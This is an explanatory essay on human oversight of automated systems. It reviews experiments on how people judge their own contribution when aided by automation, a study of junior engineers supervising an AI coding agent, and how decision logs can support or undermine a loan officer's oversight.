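Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the 2018 model on 60 students who played quality inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it came from a longer, "defective" group or a shorter, "intact" one, while a red or green light showed what an automated system thought. The two groups overlapped more for half the students, which made them worse judges. Every student used both an accurate system and a less accurate one. (One line of the paper misprints the expanded formula, which should be [H(*X*,*Y*) − H(*Y*)]/H(*X*), where *X* is the person's action.)

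| Student's own ability | System | Score with the best use of the system | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close except when weak judges used an accurate system. Those students contributed almost four times as much as they should have and did worse than the system would have done alone. Their high scores were a sign that they overestimated themselves, so a regulator who treated those scores as proof of good oversight would have been badly wrong.

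A second experiment gave 30 weak judges two equally capable systems, one of which raised far more false alarms. Their average score was 85% with the system that raised more false alarms and 43% with the other. They also felt they had contributed more when using the system with more false alarms.

The researchers measured this feeling by asking students how far they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it. Average felt and measured contributions had a correlation of 0.94 across the six combinations of student and system in the two experiments. These averages can hide large differences between individuals, so the correlation doesn't show that each student judged their own contribution accurately. The ratings depended more on how good students thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. A loan officer who admires the software might therefore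 feel that he adds little, even in a week when he corrects it often.

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, had one person do a task with an automated aid while another watched. The two generally gave similar ratings of the first person's responsibility, but observers didn't allow enough for how capable the system was. A manager who makes the same mistake could blame an officer for an error that occurred after the officer sensibly trusted good software.

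### Who keeps control of a coding agent?

Programmers who work with AI leave much more evidence than a loan officer, because their tools can store every instruction they type (a "prompt") and every change they accept or reject. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) studied ten senior and ten junior software engineers. The juniors, who had worked for at most a year, spent half an hour trying to fix three bugs in an application with Cursor, an AI coding agent. Five of the seniors later reviewed the juniors' code, prompts and written accounts of what had gone wrong.

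Employers had already decided which AI tools the engineers could use and which data had to stay out of them, and 16 of the 20 participants said their company actively encouraged AI use. Within those limits, senior engineers said they kept control by starting with a plan, explaining it to the AI in detail and delegating pieces small enough to check.

Juniors worked in a similar way on code they knew. In unfamiliar code, some relied heavily on the agent, which one compared to "free-falling". Others rejected all its suggestions or avoided it. One junior stopped the agent when it "started spiraling" and found that the fix needed only three changed lines. Another mistakenly thought the agent was wrong to disable a component. A log of such an intervention shows that the junior exercised judgement, but not that the judgement was good. Several juniors said they wouldn't have used AI if they'd had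 much more time.

Feng and colleagues recruited participants through LinkedIn and personal referrals. They watched only the juniors fix the bugs, and the seniors may have described more disciplined habits than they have.

A study of 20 engineers proposes "prompt and code reviews", in which juniors document and justify their most important prompts and a senior checks that the reasoning is still the junior's own. The reviews would cover AI work the junior rejected as well as work they accepted. But nine of the engineers didn't know whether their employer could see their prompts. Juniors who suspect their employer can see their prompts may stop asking the AI the basic questions they most need to ask.

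When an agent acts alone for hours, people have to exercise most of their judgement beforehand. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She writes down rules, values and when the agent must pass a message to her, and later she inspects the logs and revises her instructions. These instructions, with each version dated, are better evidence of her judgement than her approval of a thousand emails would be. They also help to establish whether a failure occurred because she left out a rule, because the agent misinterpreted or broke one, or because she missed the problem when she inspected the logs.

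### When records become surveillance

Detailed records give a manager more to hold against the officer. If the bank stores every first answer and change of mind, the officer may choose whatever will be easiest to defend later. He might enter "refuse" as his first answer to the groomer's application because he expects the software to recommend refusal. The record might then not show what he actually thought. Monitoring can also be stressful without improving the work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but a small increase in stress.

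A defender of records can reply that the officer is already under surveillance, and that a fuller record could help him because the monthly sheet leaves out his reasons. It also matters who reads the record and what they judge. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically when they expect to explain their decision process to someone whose views they don't know. When they know that person's views, they tend to conform to them.

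The loan officer knows that his manager dislikes overrides. The bank could have someone outside his department review a sample of his files, including ones where he agreed with the software, before anyone knows whether the loans will be repaid. It could also keep his first answers out of decisions about pay. These measures would reduce the pressure on him but not remove it, because the record could be used against him in court as well as in his defence.

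Even a fair record is of little use if the officer can't act on what he sees. The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues divides oversight into monitoring and intervening, and sets conditions for each. To monitor, a person needs access to the relevant information and has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The officer would need the cause of the bankruptcy on his screen, and would have to spot it within four minutes and know that the model ignores it. To intervene, the person needs authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention has to be feasible. The paragraph of reasons makes an override less feasible, and the monthly sheet makes the officer less willing. A log of his decisions wouldn't show which of these conditions was missing.

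The framework also separates the person who reviews individual outputs from the people who watch for patterns and can change the system, and from those who enforce the rules. Written reasons may be most useful to the people who watch for patterns, but reading them has to be someone's job. If forty officers write "hospital bill" next to an override, the model builder has good reason to start collecting data on the causes of bankruptcies.

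Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template in which an organisation writes down who does what, what authority they have and how they record their reasons. They tried it on four cases, including one in hiring, where they found a risk that each of two official overseers would leave the responsibility to the other. They also warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. The template came out of a seminar of specialists. The trials tested whether it was practical, but not whether organisations that use it make fewer mistakes.

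A bank that followed it would need records from other people as well as the officer, since the labels and the cut-off also reflect other people's judgements. The threshold setter could write down the date, the resale price she assumed for vans and her reasons. That would take her a few minutes and give the groomer something specific to dispute.
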